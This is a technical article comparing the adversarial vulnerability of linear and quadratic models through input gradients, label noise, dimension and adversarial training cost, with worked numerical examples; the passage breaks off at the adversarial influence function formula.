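# Are quadratic models more vulnerable to adversarial perturbations than linear ones? Input gradients, label noise and dimension

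## What makes a linear or a quadratic model vulnerable to small input changes?

A supervised learning model turns an input, such as the pixel values of an image or a patient's blood measurements, into a prediction. It is trained on examples with known correct answers, called labels. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the input that an attacker chooses to make the prediction as wrong as possible. Modern image classifiers react strongly to such changes. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) tested GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network, and found that a change with about 0.2 per cent of the image's magnitude was enough, on average, to switch the network's answer.

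Much simpler models have the same weakness. A linear model multiplies each input coordinate by a fixed weight and adds up the results. A quadratic model also uses the squares of the coordinates and the products of pairs of them. Both are simple enough for exact calculation, so comparing them shows how a little more flexibility affects vulnerability. The extra terms can make the output change more steeply with the input, which helps an attacker, but they can also bring the model closer to the truth, which leaves the attacker smaller errors to enlarge.

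Take the linear model f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ and the input x = (1, −0.5), which gives an output of 3 − 2 = 1. Suppose an attacker may move the input by a distance of 0.1. The step (0.08, −0.06) has that length but leaves the output unchanged, because 0.24 − 0.24 = 0. The step (0.06, 0.08) has the same length and raises the output by 0.18 + 0.32 = 0.5, from 1 to 1.5. The effect depends on the direction of the step, and a deliberate attacker picks a direction that does harm.

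### The two models

With two input coordinates the linear model is

f(x) = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂

and the quadratic model is

f(x) = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + a₁₁x₁² + 2a₁₂x₁x₂ + a₂₂x₂².

The new terms are two squares and one cross term. For m coordinates, we collect the weights b in a vector β and the weights a in a symmetric matrix A. The linear model is then f(x) = βᵀx and the quadratic model is f(x) = βᵀx + xᵀAx, where βᵀx is the sum of the products of matching coordinates. *Interpreting Robust Optimization via Adversarial Influence Functions* (Deng, Dwork and colleagues, 2020) compares the same two classes. It lets A be any square matrix, but averaging A with its transpose leaves every prediction unchanged, so requiring symmetry doesn't restrict the model. Either model may also include a constant.

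Not counting the constant, the linear model has m coefficients. The quadratic model has those m, plus m squares and m(m−1)/2 cross terms, for a total of m(m+3)/2. The counts are 2 and 5 for m = 2, and 100 and 5,150 for m = 100, where nearly all of the difference comes from cross terms. With m = 100, a training set of 1,000 samples is ample for the linear model, but the quadratic model has about five times as many coefficients as samples, so it can in general fit every label exactly, including the wrong ones.

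The input gradient is the vector of derivatives of the output with respect to the input coordinates, and its length measures how steep the model is at a given input. For the linear model it is β, the same everywhere. For the quadratic model it is β + 2Ax, which changes from place to place. Let every entry of A equal 1 in the small example, so that the quadratic model becomes

f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ + (x₁ + x₂)².

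At x = (1, −0.5), the quadratic model's gradient is (4, 5), which has length 6.40. At x = (1, −2.5), it is (0, 1), which has length 1. The linear model's gradient has length 5 everywhere, so the quadratic model is steeper than the linear one at some inputs and much flatter at others.

### The largest change in output

The damage an attacker can do depends on the perturbation budget, which limits the input change δ. A budget consists of a maximum size ε and a norm, which measures the size of δ. An ℓ2 budget limits the ordinary length of δ, the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates, so the attacker can concentrate the change in one coordinate or spread it over many. An ℓ∞ budget limits each coordinate separately, so every coordinate can change by ε at once.

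Perturbing the input of a linear model by δ changes its output by exactly βᵀδ, wherever the input lies. The largest change that a δ of size 1 can cause is, by definition, the dual norm of β, written ‖β‖\*. The largest change for a δ of size at most ε is therefore exactly ε‖β‖\*. The ℓ2 norm is its own dual, and the ℓ1 norm, the sum of absolute values, is dual to the ℓ∞ norm (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023, *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*).

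| Budget of size ε | What it limits | Worst output change, linear model | For β = (3, 4), ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | length of the change | ε times the length of β | 0.5 |
| ℓ∞ | each coordinate of the change | ε times the sum of the absolute weights | 0.7 |
| ℓ1 | sum of the absolute changes | ε times the largest absolute weight | 0.4 |

The best attack depends on the norm that limits the perturbation. Under ℓ2, the attacker steps in the direction of the gradient. Under ℓ∞, the attacker moves every coordinate by the full ε in the direction of its gradient's sign, and under ℓ1, the attacker changes only the coordinate with the largest weight. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2019) points out that the contributions of the coordinates add up in all such attacks, whereas they largely cancel under random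 noise. The sign-based step is also the basis of the fast gradient sign method in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), which attributes the vulnerability of neural networks to their being too nearly linear.

For the quadratic model, expanding the square gives

f(x + δ) − f(x) = (β + 2Ax)ᵀδ + δᵀAδ.

The first term is the linear formula again, with the local gradient in place of β. Under an ℓ2 budget it is at most ε‖β + 2Ax‖. The second term is at most ε²‖A‖, where ‖A‖ is the largest absolute eigenvalue of A, the strongest curvature of the model in any direction. Together,

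largest change in output ≤ ε‖β + 2Ax‖ + ε²‖A‖.

This bound is a direct calculation, not a published theorem. In the example, ‖A‖ = 2. At (1, −0.5) with ε = 0.1, the bound is 0.640 + 0.020 = 0.660, and the true worst change matches it to three decimals because the gradient points almost exactly along the direction of strongest curvature. At (1, −2.5), the bound is 0.100 + 0.020 = 0.120, but the true worst change is about 0.112 because the two directions differ there and no single perturbation maximizes both terms. The curvature term is proportional to ε², so for small ε the gradient mostly determines the worst change, except near inputs where the gradient vanishes.

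Under an ℓ∞ budget, the same steps give ε times the ℓ1 norm of the gradient, plus at most ε² times the sum of the absolute entries of A. The exact worst case is harder to find here because the attacker has to search the 2ᵐ corners of a cube. Deng and colleagues point out that robust optimisation, fitting a model against its worst-case inputs, is NP-hard for quadratic models when the budget has flat sides, as the ℓ∞ cube does. No known method solves such problems efficiently in general.

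Budgets in different norms and dimensions are not directly comparable. If each of m coordinates moves by 0.01, the ℓ∞ size of the change is 0.01 whatever m is, but its ℓ2 length is 0.01√m, or 0.1 at m = 100. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues therefore let an ℓ2 budget grow like √m to keep the change per coordinate fixed. Deng and colleagues get much the same scaling by letting the attacker move an input by ε times the average ℓ2 length of the inputs. For MNIST's handwritten digits, which have 784 pixels and an average length of 9.21, an ε of 0.01 allows a change of length 0.092. A claim that vulnerability grows with dimension means little unless the reader knows which of these budgets is held fixed.

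### From output change to loss

A change in output matters only if it makes the prediction worse. Regression predicts a numerical label y, and the usual penalty is the squared loss r², where the residual r = y − f(x) is the label minus the prediction. The attacker may change the input but not the label, a convention that *Robust Linear Regression* (2023) states explicitly. The attacker therefore increases the loss most by pushing the prediction further in the direction in which it is already wrong.

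For a linear model this plan has an exact result, which Ribeiro and Schön (2022), in *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks*, prove: the attacked loss is (|r| + ε‖β‖\*)². Multiplied out, it is

r² + 2ε|r|‖β‖\* + ε²‖β‖\*².

The middle term is the first-order rise, the part proportional to ε. The corresponding term for any differentiable model follows from a general lemma of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, by which a small attack raises the loss by ε times the dual norm of the gradient of the loss. The gradient of r² with respect to the input is −2r∇f(x), where ∇f(x) is the input gradient of the model. For linear and quadratic models alike, then,

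first-order rise in loss = 2ε|r|‖∇f(x)‖,

with ‖∇f(x)‖ measured in the dual of the attacker's norm.

To first order, a small attack raises the loss in proportion to the product of the residual and the gradient, which is the main reason why the comparison between the two models has no obvious answer. A weak attack can raise the loss of a steep model with tiny residuals less than that of a flat model with large ones. For a linear model with β = (3, 4), ε = 0.1 and a residual of 1, an ℓ2 attack raises the loss from 1 to 1.5² = 2.25. The first-order term accounts for 1 of this increase and the ε² term for 0.25. With a residual of 0, only the ε² term remains. The two terms are equal when |r| is half of ε‖β‖\*, here 0.25, so the first-order formula understates the damage on inputs that the model already predicts very accurately.

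Even a model that has learned the true function exactly has nonzero residuals on new data, because labels contain noise. Label noise is the part of a label that the input does not determine, such as measurement error in regression or a wrong class label in classification. If the noise ξ is Gaussian with variance σ_ξ², this model's residuals have an average absolute size of √(2/π)σ_ξ, about 0.80σ_ξ. An attack's effect on the loss depends on the residual multiplied by the gradient.

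### From output change to a changed decision

A two-class classifier takes its answer from the sign of the score f(x), so an attacker succeeds by pushing the score through zero. Whether a small change is enough depends on the distance from the input to the decision boundary, the set of points where f is zero. For a linear classifier, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues give this distance as exactly |f(x)|/‖β‖, the margin divided by the length of the gradient. In the example, with ℓ2 distances, the score is 1 and the gradient has length 5, so the boundary is 0.2 away. An attacker with a budget of 0.1 can move the score by at most 0.5, which is not enough to change the answer.

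A large gradient alone therefore doesn't show that a classifier is vulnerable. Multiplying f by ten makes both its gradient and its margin ten times as large, but leaves every decision and every distance to the decision boundary unchanged. In regression, the labels fix the scale of f, so it can't be rescaled freely.

For a curved model, the ratio of margin to gradient only estimates the distance to the boundary. At (1, −0.5), the quadratic model has a score of 1.25 and a gradient of length 6.40, so the ratio is 0.195, slightly below the linear model's 0.2. The true distance is about 0.209, because the squared term makes the gradient shrink as the input moves toward the boundary. The quadratic model is therefore harder to fool at this input than the linear one, despite its larger gradient. The ratio can also overestimate the distance. The function x₁² − 0.01 has a gradient of zero at x₁ =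 0, so the ratio is infinite, but the boundary is only 0.1 away.

To handle curvature, the DeepFool algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues replaces the model with its tangent plane, steps to where that plane crosses zero, and repeats from the new point until the predicted class changes. They do not claim that it always finds the shortest perturbation. *Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) confirms that it does not always do so, because the shortest perturbation must meet the boundary at a right angle and DeepFool's perturbations often do not. With more than two classes, the same first-order estimate holds for each rival class, as *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization* (2018) derives. The estimate is then the difference between the two classes' scores divided by the length of the difference between their gradients. *Neural Expansion* (2026) keeps the error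 of the linear approximation as an explicit term, which reduces the distance that the margin can guarantee.

Distance to the boundary also doesn't measure accuracy. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) defines robustness as the average of this distance over the inputs, which doesn't depend on the true labels. A classifier that gives the same answer to every input is therefore perfectly robust by this measure, even though it is useless.

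### Adversarial risk and adversarial cost

The adversarial risk of a fixed model is its expected loss when an attacker changes every input in the worst way within the budget. The damage from the attack is this risk minus the ordinary risk, which is the expected loss on unchanged inputs. The robustness gap between a quadratic and a linear model is the difference in that damage under the same attack.

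The adversarial cost, which Deng and colleagues also call model sensitivity, is the loss of the best adversarially trained model minus the loss of the best ordinarily trained model, both measured on unperturbed data. Adversarial training fits a model to minimise its loss on worst-case perturbed inputs instead of the original ones. A small adversarial cost means that a model class loses little accuracy when trained for robustness, but it does not measure how robust the class becomes.

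A case with known formulas shows how far apart the two can lie. Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020), in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, study a linear truth with label noise and independent Gaussian inputs of variance 1. For a linear model that has learned the true β exactly, their formula for the adversarial risk under an ℓ2 attack reduces to

σ_ξ² + ε²‖β‖² + 2√(2/π) ε‖β‖σ_ξ.

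With β = (3, 4), σ_ξ = 1 and ε = 0.1, the ordinary risk is 1 and the adversarial risk is 1 + 0.25 + 0.80 = 2.05. The attack roughly doubles the loss even though the model itself has no error. Most of the increase, 0.80, comes from the product of the gradient and the label noise.

Adversarial training hardly helps here. Javanmard and colleagues prove that with unlimited data, the best linear model under attack is the true model with its weights scaled down. With the numbers above, their equations give a scaling factor of 0.981, which changes the weights from (3, 4) to about (2.94, 3.93). The adversarial risk falls from 2.048 to 2.036, while the ordinary risk rises by about 0.009, less than a hundredth of the increase in risk that the attack causes.

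Without label noise, adversarial training with a budget this small leaves the weights at (3, 4), because any shrinking would introduce residuals that raise the adversarial loss more than the flatter slope lowers it. The adversarial cost is therefore exactly zero, even though the attack still raises the loss by 0.25. Two model classes can thus rank differently by adversarial cost than by damage under attack, so evidence about one measure cannot replace evidence about the other.

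### The running example

To compare the two models on equal terms one needs a truth that the quadratic model can express and the linear model cannot. Deng and colleagues use the following one for their theorem on adversarial cost, and it serves equally well for the input gradient. The m input coordinates are independent Gaussians with mean zero and variance σ_x², and the labels are

y = β₁ᵀx + (β₂ᵀx)² + ξ,

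where ξ is Gaussian label noise of variance σ_ξ², independent of x. Both β₁ and β₂ are vectors with m entries. The first sets the linear part of the truth. The second picks out a single direction in which the truth bends, and its length sets how strongly.

The quadratic model can represent the true function exactly, with β = β₁ and A = β₂β₂ᵀ, so with unlimited data its residual is only the label noise. The best linear model also has β = β₁, because the squared term is uncorrelated with every input coordinate when the inputs are symmetric around zero. But it cannot fit the curvature, so its residual contains both the noise and the part of the true function that it misses, its misfit. If the linear model includes a constant, the constant absorbs the average of the squared term, σ_x²‖β₂‖², and the misfit has mean square 2σ_x⁴‖β₂‖⁴. Without a constant, as in the definition of Deng and colleagues,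 the mean square is 3σ_x⁴‖β₂‖⁴. These figures follow from the moments of the Gaussian distribution.

The small example, with β₁ = (3, 4) and β₂ = (1, 1), fits this pattern. For σ_x = σ_ξ = 1, the best quadratic model has a mean squared residual of 1, which is entirely due to label noise. The best linear model has a mean squared residual of 9 with a constant and 13 without one. The linear model's gradient has length 5 at every input, while the quadratic model's gradient varies with the input. The linear model's much larger residuals make it more vulnerable, and whether the quadratic model's slopes are steep enough to offset this difference depends on the length of its gradient at a typical input.

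## How much do squared and cross terms raise the input gradient?

In the small example with β₁ = (3, 4), β₂ = (1, 1) and σ_x = σ_ξ = 1, the squared length of the quadratic model's gradient averages 25 + 16 = 41 over the inputs. Its root-mean-square length is therefore 6.40, about 28 per cent more than the linear model's 5. The quadratic model still has the lower expected loss under an ℓ2 attack with ε = 0.1, because its residuals are smaller. Numerical integration over inputs and noise gives an expected loss of about 2.3 for the quadratic model, up from 1 without the attack, and about 11.3 for the linear model, up from 9. By a rough calculation, the quadratic model's loss exceeds the linear model's only once ε reaches about 0.8, almost one standard deviation of an input coordinate.

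These figures assume that both models have learned their best coefficients exactly, which takes unlimited data. On a finite sample, least squares also fits some of the label noise. This adds a random error to every coefficient, and each error slightly changes the input gradient. The quadratic model has far more of these errors than the linear one, so how much its extra terms raise the gradient depends on the sample size and the label noise as well as the true curvature.

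### A measure of the typical slope

The quadratic model's gradient varies with the input, so a comparison needs an average. The mean squared gradient E‖∇f(x)‖² is convenient because it splits into a separate term for each cause. Dohmatob and Bietti (2022), in *On the (Non-)Robustness of Two-Layer Neural Networks in Different Learning Regimes*, use its square root to measure robustness. They prove that for a small attack budget ε, the mean square of the worst change in output is ε² times the mean squared gradient. This holds for any norm that limits the attack, provided the gradient is measured in the dual norm.

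The obvious alternative is the Lipschitz constant, the steepest slope found anywhere. Dohmatob and Bietti reject it because it can be far larger than the slope at typical inputs. Their example is a quadratic function whose curvature lies mostly in one direction, and the running example has this form. The quadratic part of the true function, (β₂ᵀx)², has a root-mean-square slope of 2σ_x‖β₂‖². Its steepest slope among inputs of typical length σ_x√m is √m times as large, or ten times for m = 100, but it occurs only at inputs parallel to β₂.

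The mean squared gradient is computed without the labels, so it measures the typical change in output under attack but not the rise in loss.

### The mean squared gradient of each model

Suppose that ordinary least squares fits both models, each with a constant, to n samples of the running example, and that n is well above m². To leading order, the mean squared gradients are then

quadratic: ‖β₁‖² + 4σ_x²‖β₂‖⁴ + σ_ξ²m(m+2)/(nσ_x²)

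linear: ‖β₁‖² + [mσ_ξ² + (2m+8)‖β₂‖⁴σ_x⁴]/(nσ_x²).

Both formulas are direct calculations from the set-up of Deng and colleagues, not published theorems. The averages run over new inputs and over training sets. Sorted by cause, the terms are:

| Source of slope | Linear model | Quadratic model |
|---|---|---|
| Linear part of the truth | ‖β₁‖² | ‖β₁‖² |
| Curvature of the truth | 0 | 4σ_x²‖β₂‖⁴ |
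| Fitted label noise | mσ_ξ²/(nσ_x²) | m(m+2)σ_ξ²/(nσ_x²) |
| Misfit | (2m+8)σ_x²‖β₂‖⁴/n | 0 |

The quadratic model always has the larger mean squared gradient in this setting. Its label-noise term is (m + 2) times the linear model's. Its curvature term is also larger than the linear model's misfit term whenever n exceeds (m + 4)/2, which holds by a wide margin when n is well above m².

The first two rows come from the gradient of the true function, β₁ + 2(β₂ᵀx)β₂. The inner product of its two parts averages to zero because β₂ᵀx has mean zero. The squared length of the second part is 4(β₂ᵀx)²‖β₂‖², and (β₂ᵀx)² averages σ_x²‖β₂‖², which gives 4σ_x²‖β₂‖⁴. A model that reproduces the true function must have this gradient, however much data it is trained on.

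A model that misses the curvature is flatter and less accurate, by linked amounts. The linear model's error from missing it has mean square 2σ_x⁴‖β₂‖⁴. The part of the gradient it leaves out has mean square 4σ_x²‖β₂‖⁴, which is 2/σ_x² times as large. Dohmatob and Bietti find the same tradeoff in two-layer networks with squared activations, fully trained on unlimited data from a purely quadratic function. A network with too few hidden units learns only the directions of strongest curvature. The ratio of its mean squared gradient to the true function's, plus the ratio of its test error to that of a model that always outputs zero, then equals one.

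### How label noise becomes slope

The label-noise term of the quadratic model follows from writing the model in a different basis. Instead of x₁, x₁² and x₁x₂, take functions that are uncorrelated with each other under Gaussian inputs and have mean square 1:

| Kind of function | Example | Number | Mean squared gradient of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| First degree | x₁/σ_x | m | 1/σ_x² |
| Square | (x₁² − σ_x²)/(√2σ_x²) | m | 2/σ_x² |
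| Cross term | x₁x₂/σ_x² | m(m−1)/2 | 2/σ_x² |

Together with a constant, these functions span the same model class, so least squares arrives at the same predictions. Subtracting σ_x² from the square makes it uncorrelated with the constant. Dividing by √2σ_x² gives it variance 1, because x₁² has variance 2σ_x⁴. (Dohmatob and Bietti list t² − 1 as a member of an orthonormal basis without the factor √2, which it needs.)

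When n is far larger than the number of functions, the error in the weight that least squares gives to one such function h is close to the average of h(x)ξ over the n training samples. The noise ξ is independent of x and h has mean square 1, so each product has mean zero and variance σ_ξ², and the average of n of them has variance σ_ξ²/n. The weight of every function in the table therefore has a random error of the same size, whether or not the truth contains that function. Errors in the weights of different functions are uncorrelated.

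The gradients of the functions differ, however. The gradient of x₁/σ_x has one nonzero entry, 1/σ_x, so its squared length is 1/σ_x² everywhere. The gradient of x₁x₂/σ_x² has entries x₂/σ_x² and x₁/σ_x², and its squared length averages 2σ_x²/σ_x⁴ = 2/σ_x². The gradient of the square has one nonzero entry, √2x₁/σ_x², and its squared length has the same average. On average, a weight error in a second-degree function produces twice as much squared gradient as the same error in a first-degree function.

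Because the weight errors are uncorrelated, their contributions add. In units of σ_ξ²/(nσ_x²), the m first-degree functions contribute m, the squares 2m and the cross terms m(m−1), for a total of m² + 2m = m(m+2). For m = 100 the total is 10,200, compared with 100 for the linear model and 300 if only the squares are added. The cross terms contribute the other 9,900, which is nearly all the extra slope from noise.

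For the linear model, the sum contains only the first-degree functions and reduces to mσ_ξ²/(nσ_x²). Ribeiro and Schön show that when the true function is linear and the inputs have variance 1, noise contributes σ_ξ²γ/(1−γ) to the mean squared length of the coefficient vector, where γ = m/n, in the limit of large m and n. The two expressions agree for small γ.

### Why misfit acts as noise in the linear model

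The linear model also gains slope from the misfit (β₂ᵀx)² − σ_x²‖β₂‖² in its residual. This misfit is a fixed function of the input, so it is present even when the labels have no errors. Averaged over all possible inputs, it is uncorrelated with every coordinate, but in a finite sample some correlation remains by chance, and least squares fits it.

Buja, Berk and colleagues (2014) show the effect without label noise in *Models as Approximations, Part I*. They draw two sets of five points from the same curve and fit a straight line to each. The lines differ because the points fall on different stretches of the curve. If the true function were a straight line, both fits would recover it. They therefore split the sampling variance of the coefficients into one part from label noise and another from nonlinearity, both of which fall like 1/n.

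In the running example, their variance formula gives the misfit part of the mean squared coefficient error as the average of (misfit)² × ‖x‖², divided by nσ_x⁴. The direction along β₂ contributes 10 units of σ_x⁶‖β₂‖⁴ to that average, and each of the other m − 1 directions contributes 2, for a total of 2m + 8. Independent noise with the same variance as the misfit would contribute 2 units in every direction, or 2m in total. The extra 8 arises because the misfit is largest at inputs far out along β₂, which also have the most influence on the estimated slope in that direction.

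The correction is small for large m, but on real data misfit can behave quite differently from plain noise. Buja and colleagues fit a linear model to 505 census tracts in Los Angeles and compare the usual standard errors, which treat residuals as plain noise, with robust ones that allow for both misfit and uneven noise. The robust standard error is 1.84 times the usual one for the share of industrial buildings, but only 0.58 times for median income. The figure 2m + 8 is therefore specific to Gaussian inputs and a true function that curves in a single direction.

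Misfit could also bias the coefficients, because least squares with random inputs is generally biased when the model is wrong (*Misspecified regressions with mixed regressors*, 2026). Even a bias of order 1/n would matter here, since its product with β₁ would be as large as the noise terms. In the running example the bias is zero, because reversing the sign of every input gives an equally likely training set in which the misfit is the same but the coefficient error it causes has the opposite sign.

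### One hundred inputs and 100,000 samples

We can isolate the effect of label noise by setting β₂ = 0, so that the true function has no curvature and both models can represent it exactly. With m = 100, n = 100,000 and σ_x = σ_ξ = 1, the quadratic model has 5,150 coefficients and about 19 samples per coefficient.

The noise part of the quadratic model's mean squared gradient is 10,200/100,000 = 0.102, which gives a root-mean-square noise gradient of 0.319. For the linear model, the values are 0.001 and 0.032. The quadratic model's noise gradient is therefore about ten times as large, even though the true function is exactly linear and the true coefficients of the squared and cross terms are all zero.

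Ordinary test error barely reflects this. Each basis function adds σ_ξ²/n to the expected squared error on new data, which raises it from the unavoidable noise of 1 to about 1.001 for the linear model and 1.05 for the quadratic one. The quadratic model's test error is therefore only about 5 per cent higher.

These values are leading-order approximations. Mourtada (2019) proves in *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares* that, for any input distribution, the expected excess error of least squares with d coefficients is at least σ_ξ²d/(n−d+1) when the model class contains the truth. The quadratic model has d = 5,151 coefficients, including the constant, so its expected excess error is at least 0.054 instead of 0.052. The finite-sample correction is therefore about 5 per cent or somewhat more, and the noise gradient needs a similar one.

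A noise slope of 0.319 matters most when the true slope is small, meaning that the inputs predict the labels only weakly. The noise is independent of the true slope, so their squares add. With ‖β₁‖ = 1, the root-mean-square total gradient is √1.102 = 1.05 for the quadratic model and 1.0005 for the linear one, so the attacker gains about 5 per cent. With ‖β₁‖ = 0.32, noise and signal contribute equally in the quadratic model, making it about 1.4 times as steep as the linear model.

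When β₁ = 0, the labels are pure noise and the best prediction is a constant. An ℓ2 attack with ε = 0.1 raises the linear model's loss by about 0.005 and the quadratic model's by about 0.05. The quadratic model's increase is as large as its entire excess error without an attack.

### The same slopes under other budgets

An ℓ2 budget of 0.1 is about 1 per cent of the typical input length here, since a vector of 100 independent standard Gaussian coordinates has an average length of 9.98. A perturbation of this size moves the quadratic model's output by about 0.032 through the noise slope alone, and the linear model's by about 0.003. Deng and colleagues define their budget relative to input length. With such a budget, these changes in output don't depend on the input scale σ_x, because the noise slope is proportional to 1/σ_x and the budget to σ_x.

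Under an ℓ∞ budget, the relevant size of the gradient is its ℓ1 norm. Ribeiro and Schön recall that the ℓ1 norm of a vector lies between its ℓ2 norm and √m times its ℓ2 norm. The noise gradient's ℓ1 norm is near the upper bound, because fitted noise spreads about evenly over all coordinates. If its entries behave like independent Gaussians, the ratio of its ℓ1 norm to its ℓ2 norm is √(2/π)√m, or about 8 for m = 100. In their experiments with random projections, Ribeiro and Schön estimate the factor multiplying √m at about 0.8. The noise part of the ℓ1 norm is then about 2.5 for the quadratic model and 0.25 for the linear model. Moving every coordinate by 0.01 changes the quadratic model's output by about 0.025 and the linear model's by about 0.0025.

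The ratio between the two noise slopes is still ten, but both are now larger relative to a true slope that depends on few coordinates. Let β₁ have a single nonzero entry of 1, so that its ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms are both 1. Under an ℓ2 attack, the quadratic model is 5 per cent steeper than the linear one, as before. Under an ℓ∞ attack, the slope is the ℓ1 norm, which is typically about 3.5 for the quadratic model and 1.25 for the linear one, so the same two fitted models differ by a factor of 2.8. Most of the quadratic model's ℓ1 norm comes from noise.

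The definition of Deng and colleagues also allows a 1 per cent relative budget in the ℓ∞ norm. For m = 100, the largest absolute coordinate of a typical input is about 2.75, so every coordinate may move by up to 0.0275. The noise slopes then shift the outputs by about 0.07 and 0.007, more than twice as much as under the 1 per cent ℓ2 budget. Ribeiro and Schön show that this largest coordinate grows only like √(log m), whereas the average ℓ2 length grows like √m.

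*A Fundamental Accuracy–Robustness Trade-off in Regression and Classification* (2024) gives a more general result with the same √m factor between the norms. It covers targets of any fixed degree, including degree 1 (linear regression). For inputs with uncorrelated coordinates of variance 1 and a constant signal-to-noise ratio, it finds that no robustness can be guaranteed against ℓ∞ perturbations larger than order 1/√m.

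### The break-even budget

When the true function is curved, the quadratic model usually has lower loss than the linear one without an attack, because it has no misfit. But its mean squared gradient is larger, so for large enough ε the ε² term in the attacked loss makes its loss higher. The break-even budget is the ε at which the two models have equal adversarial risk.

Suppose m = 100, n = 100,000 and σ_x = σ_ξ = 1, as before, and β₁ and β₂ are orthogonal, each with length 0.5. The linear model's misfit then has mean square 2 × 0.5⁴ = 0.125. Its mean squared gradient is 0.251, nearly all of it from the true slope. The quadratic model's mean squared gradient is 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.102 = 0.602, where the terms come from the true slope, the true curvature and fitted noise, respectively.

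For the linear model, the exact formula for the attacked loss gives the adversarial risk once one knows the average absolute residual, which numerical integration puts at 0.843. For the quadratic model, the same calculation with the local gradient in place of β gives a close approximation. It neglects the curvature of the model within the attacker's step, which changes the output by only about 0.01 at ε = 0.2. The effect on the loss also largely cancels on average, since this curvature helps an attacker who pushes the prediction up and hinders one who pushes it down. The results are

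linear: 1.126 + 0.845ε + 0.251ε²

quadratic: 1.052 + 1.232ε + 0.602ε².

| ℓ2 budget ε | Share of typical input length | Adversarial risk, linear | Adversarial risk, quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.126 | 1.052 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 1.213 | 1.181 |
| 0.2 | 2% | 1.305 | 1.322 |
| 0.3 | 3% | 1.402 | 1.475 |

The two risks are equal at ε ≈ 0.17, or 1.7 per cent of the typical input length. The finite-sample correction lowers this to about 0.16. The quadratic model is the better choice only below this break-even budget.

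The robustness gap compares only how much the attack raises each model's loss, and the quadratic model does worse on it at every budget in the table. At ε = 0.1, the attack adds 0.129 to the quadratic model's loss and 0.087 to the linear model's. The quadratic model is ahead at small budgets only because it is more accurate on unperturbed inputs.

Much of this result comes from fitted label noise. With unlimited data, the quadratic model would start at 1.000 and have a mean squared gradient of 0.50, and the break-even budget would rise to about 0.37. In this example, the noise learned from 100,000 samples more than halves the range of attacks for which the quadratic model is better.

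General bounds can't locate such a point. Ribeiro and Schön prove that the adversarial risk of a linear model with ordinary risk R lies between R + ε²‖β‖² and (√R + ε‖β‖)². At ε = 0.2 these bounds are 1.14 and 1.35. The calculated risk, 1.305, lies between them, but the interval is more than ten times as wide as the difference between the two models.

In the small example with β₁ = (3, 4), the attack does more damage to the linear model, and here it does more damage to the quadratic one. For unlimited data and weak curvature, a short calculation shows what separates the two cases. Suppose again that β₁ and β₂ are at right angles. The curvature lengthens the quadratic model's average gradient by a fraction of about 2σ_x²‖β₂‖⁴/‖β₁‖². The misfit enlarges the linear model's average absolute residual by a fraction of about σ_x⁴‖β₂‖⁴/σ_ξ². The first-order rise in loss is proportional to gradient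 times residual, so the quadratic model suffers more when the first fraction is the larger, that is, when

‖β₁‖²σ_x² < 2σ_ξ².

The left side is the variance of the linear part of the truth. Under a small attack, the quadratic model takes more damage than the linear one if this variance is less than twice that of the label noise, and less damage if it is greater. As long as the curvature is weak, its strength cancels out of the comparison. In the example with 100 inputs, the signal variance is 0.25 and the threshold is 2, so the quadratic model takes more damage. In the small example, the signal variance is 25 and the threshold is the same, which implies more damage to the linear model. The numerical result agrees, even though the curvature is too strong for the approximation and the vectors are nearly parallel.

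The angle between β₁ and β₂ also matters. If β₂ is parallel to β₁, weak curvature lengthens the gradient at some inputs and shortens it by the same amount at others, so its average length barely changes. A small attack then does more damage to the linear model than to the quadratic one, even when the signal is weak. Randomly chosen directions in 100 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, but β₁ and β₂ may not be in real data.

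### Conditions on the formulas

The derivation assumes Gaussian inputs, which makes the basis functions uncorrelated and determines the moments that give the factor 2/σ_x² and the count 2m + 8. Heavier-tailed inputs would especially increase the misfit part, which depends on sixth powers of the inputs. Coordinates with unequal variances would need separate terms, because the same weight error produces a steeper slope in a coordinate that varies less.

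The formulas also assume least squares without regularisation. A penalty on the size of the coefficients shrinks the noisy weights towards zero, which lowers the noise slope but adds some bias. A gradient penalty reduces the slope directly.

Sample size is the tightest limit on the leading-order formulas. With m = 100 and only 10,000 samples, they give the quadratic model an excess error of 0.52, but Mourtada's lower bound is 1.06. The noise gradient is also much larger than its formula predicts. Once there are as many coefficients as samples, the model can fit every label exactly and the derivation no longer applies. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) shows that such interpolating fits can have a very large adversarial risk even when their ordinary risk is nearly optimal.

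## Does adversarial training cost a quadratic model more than a linear one?

Adversarial training flattens a model but worsens its fit. According to a theorem that Deng and colleagues published for the running example, the linear model loses more accuracy on unperturbed data than the quadratic one when the true curvature is large compared with the noise and the dimension. The quadratic model loses more when noise and dimension dominate, as one might expect because it is usually the steeper of the two.

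The part about large curvature is correct. The other part depends on a faulty step in the proof, and a direct calculation contradicts it. When data is plentiful, the perturbation budget is small and the true function has some linear part, adversarial training harms the quadratic model at most twice as much as the linear one, regardless of input dimension. When the true function is strongly curved, it harms the quadratic model far less than the linear one.

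### The adversarial influence function

Computing the adversarial cost directly means solving the adversarial training problem, which is hard even for simple models. Deng and colleagues instead ask how fast the best coefficients start to move as the budget ε grows from zero. They call this rate the adversarial influence function. It is the derivative of θ_ε with respect to ε at ε = 0, where θ_ε denotes the coefficients that minimise the worst-case loss at budget ε.

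The idea comes from robust statistics, where an influence function measures how an estimate reacts to a small contamination of the data. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) uses the ordinary influence function to estimate how a model would change without a given training point. Retraining for every point would take too long, so the method approximates the training loss by a quadratic function around its minimum and takes a single Newton step, which is enough to reach the minimum of a quadratic.

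The adversarial version replaces the removal of one point with a small attack on all of them. Its closed form is

influence = −H⁻¹Φ.

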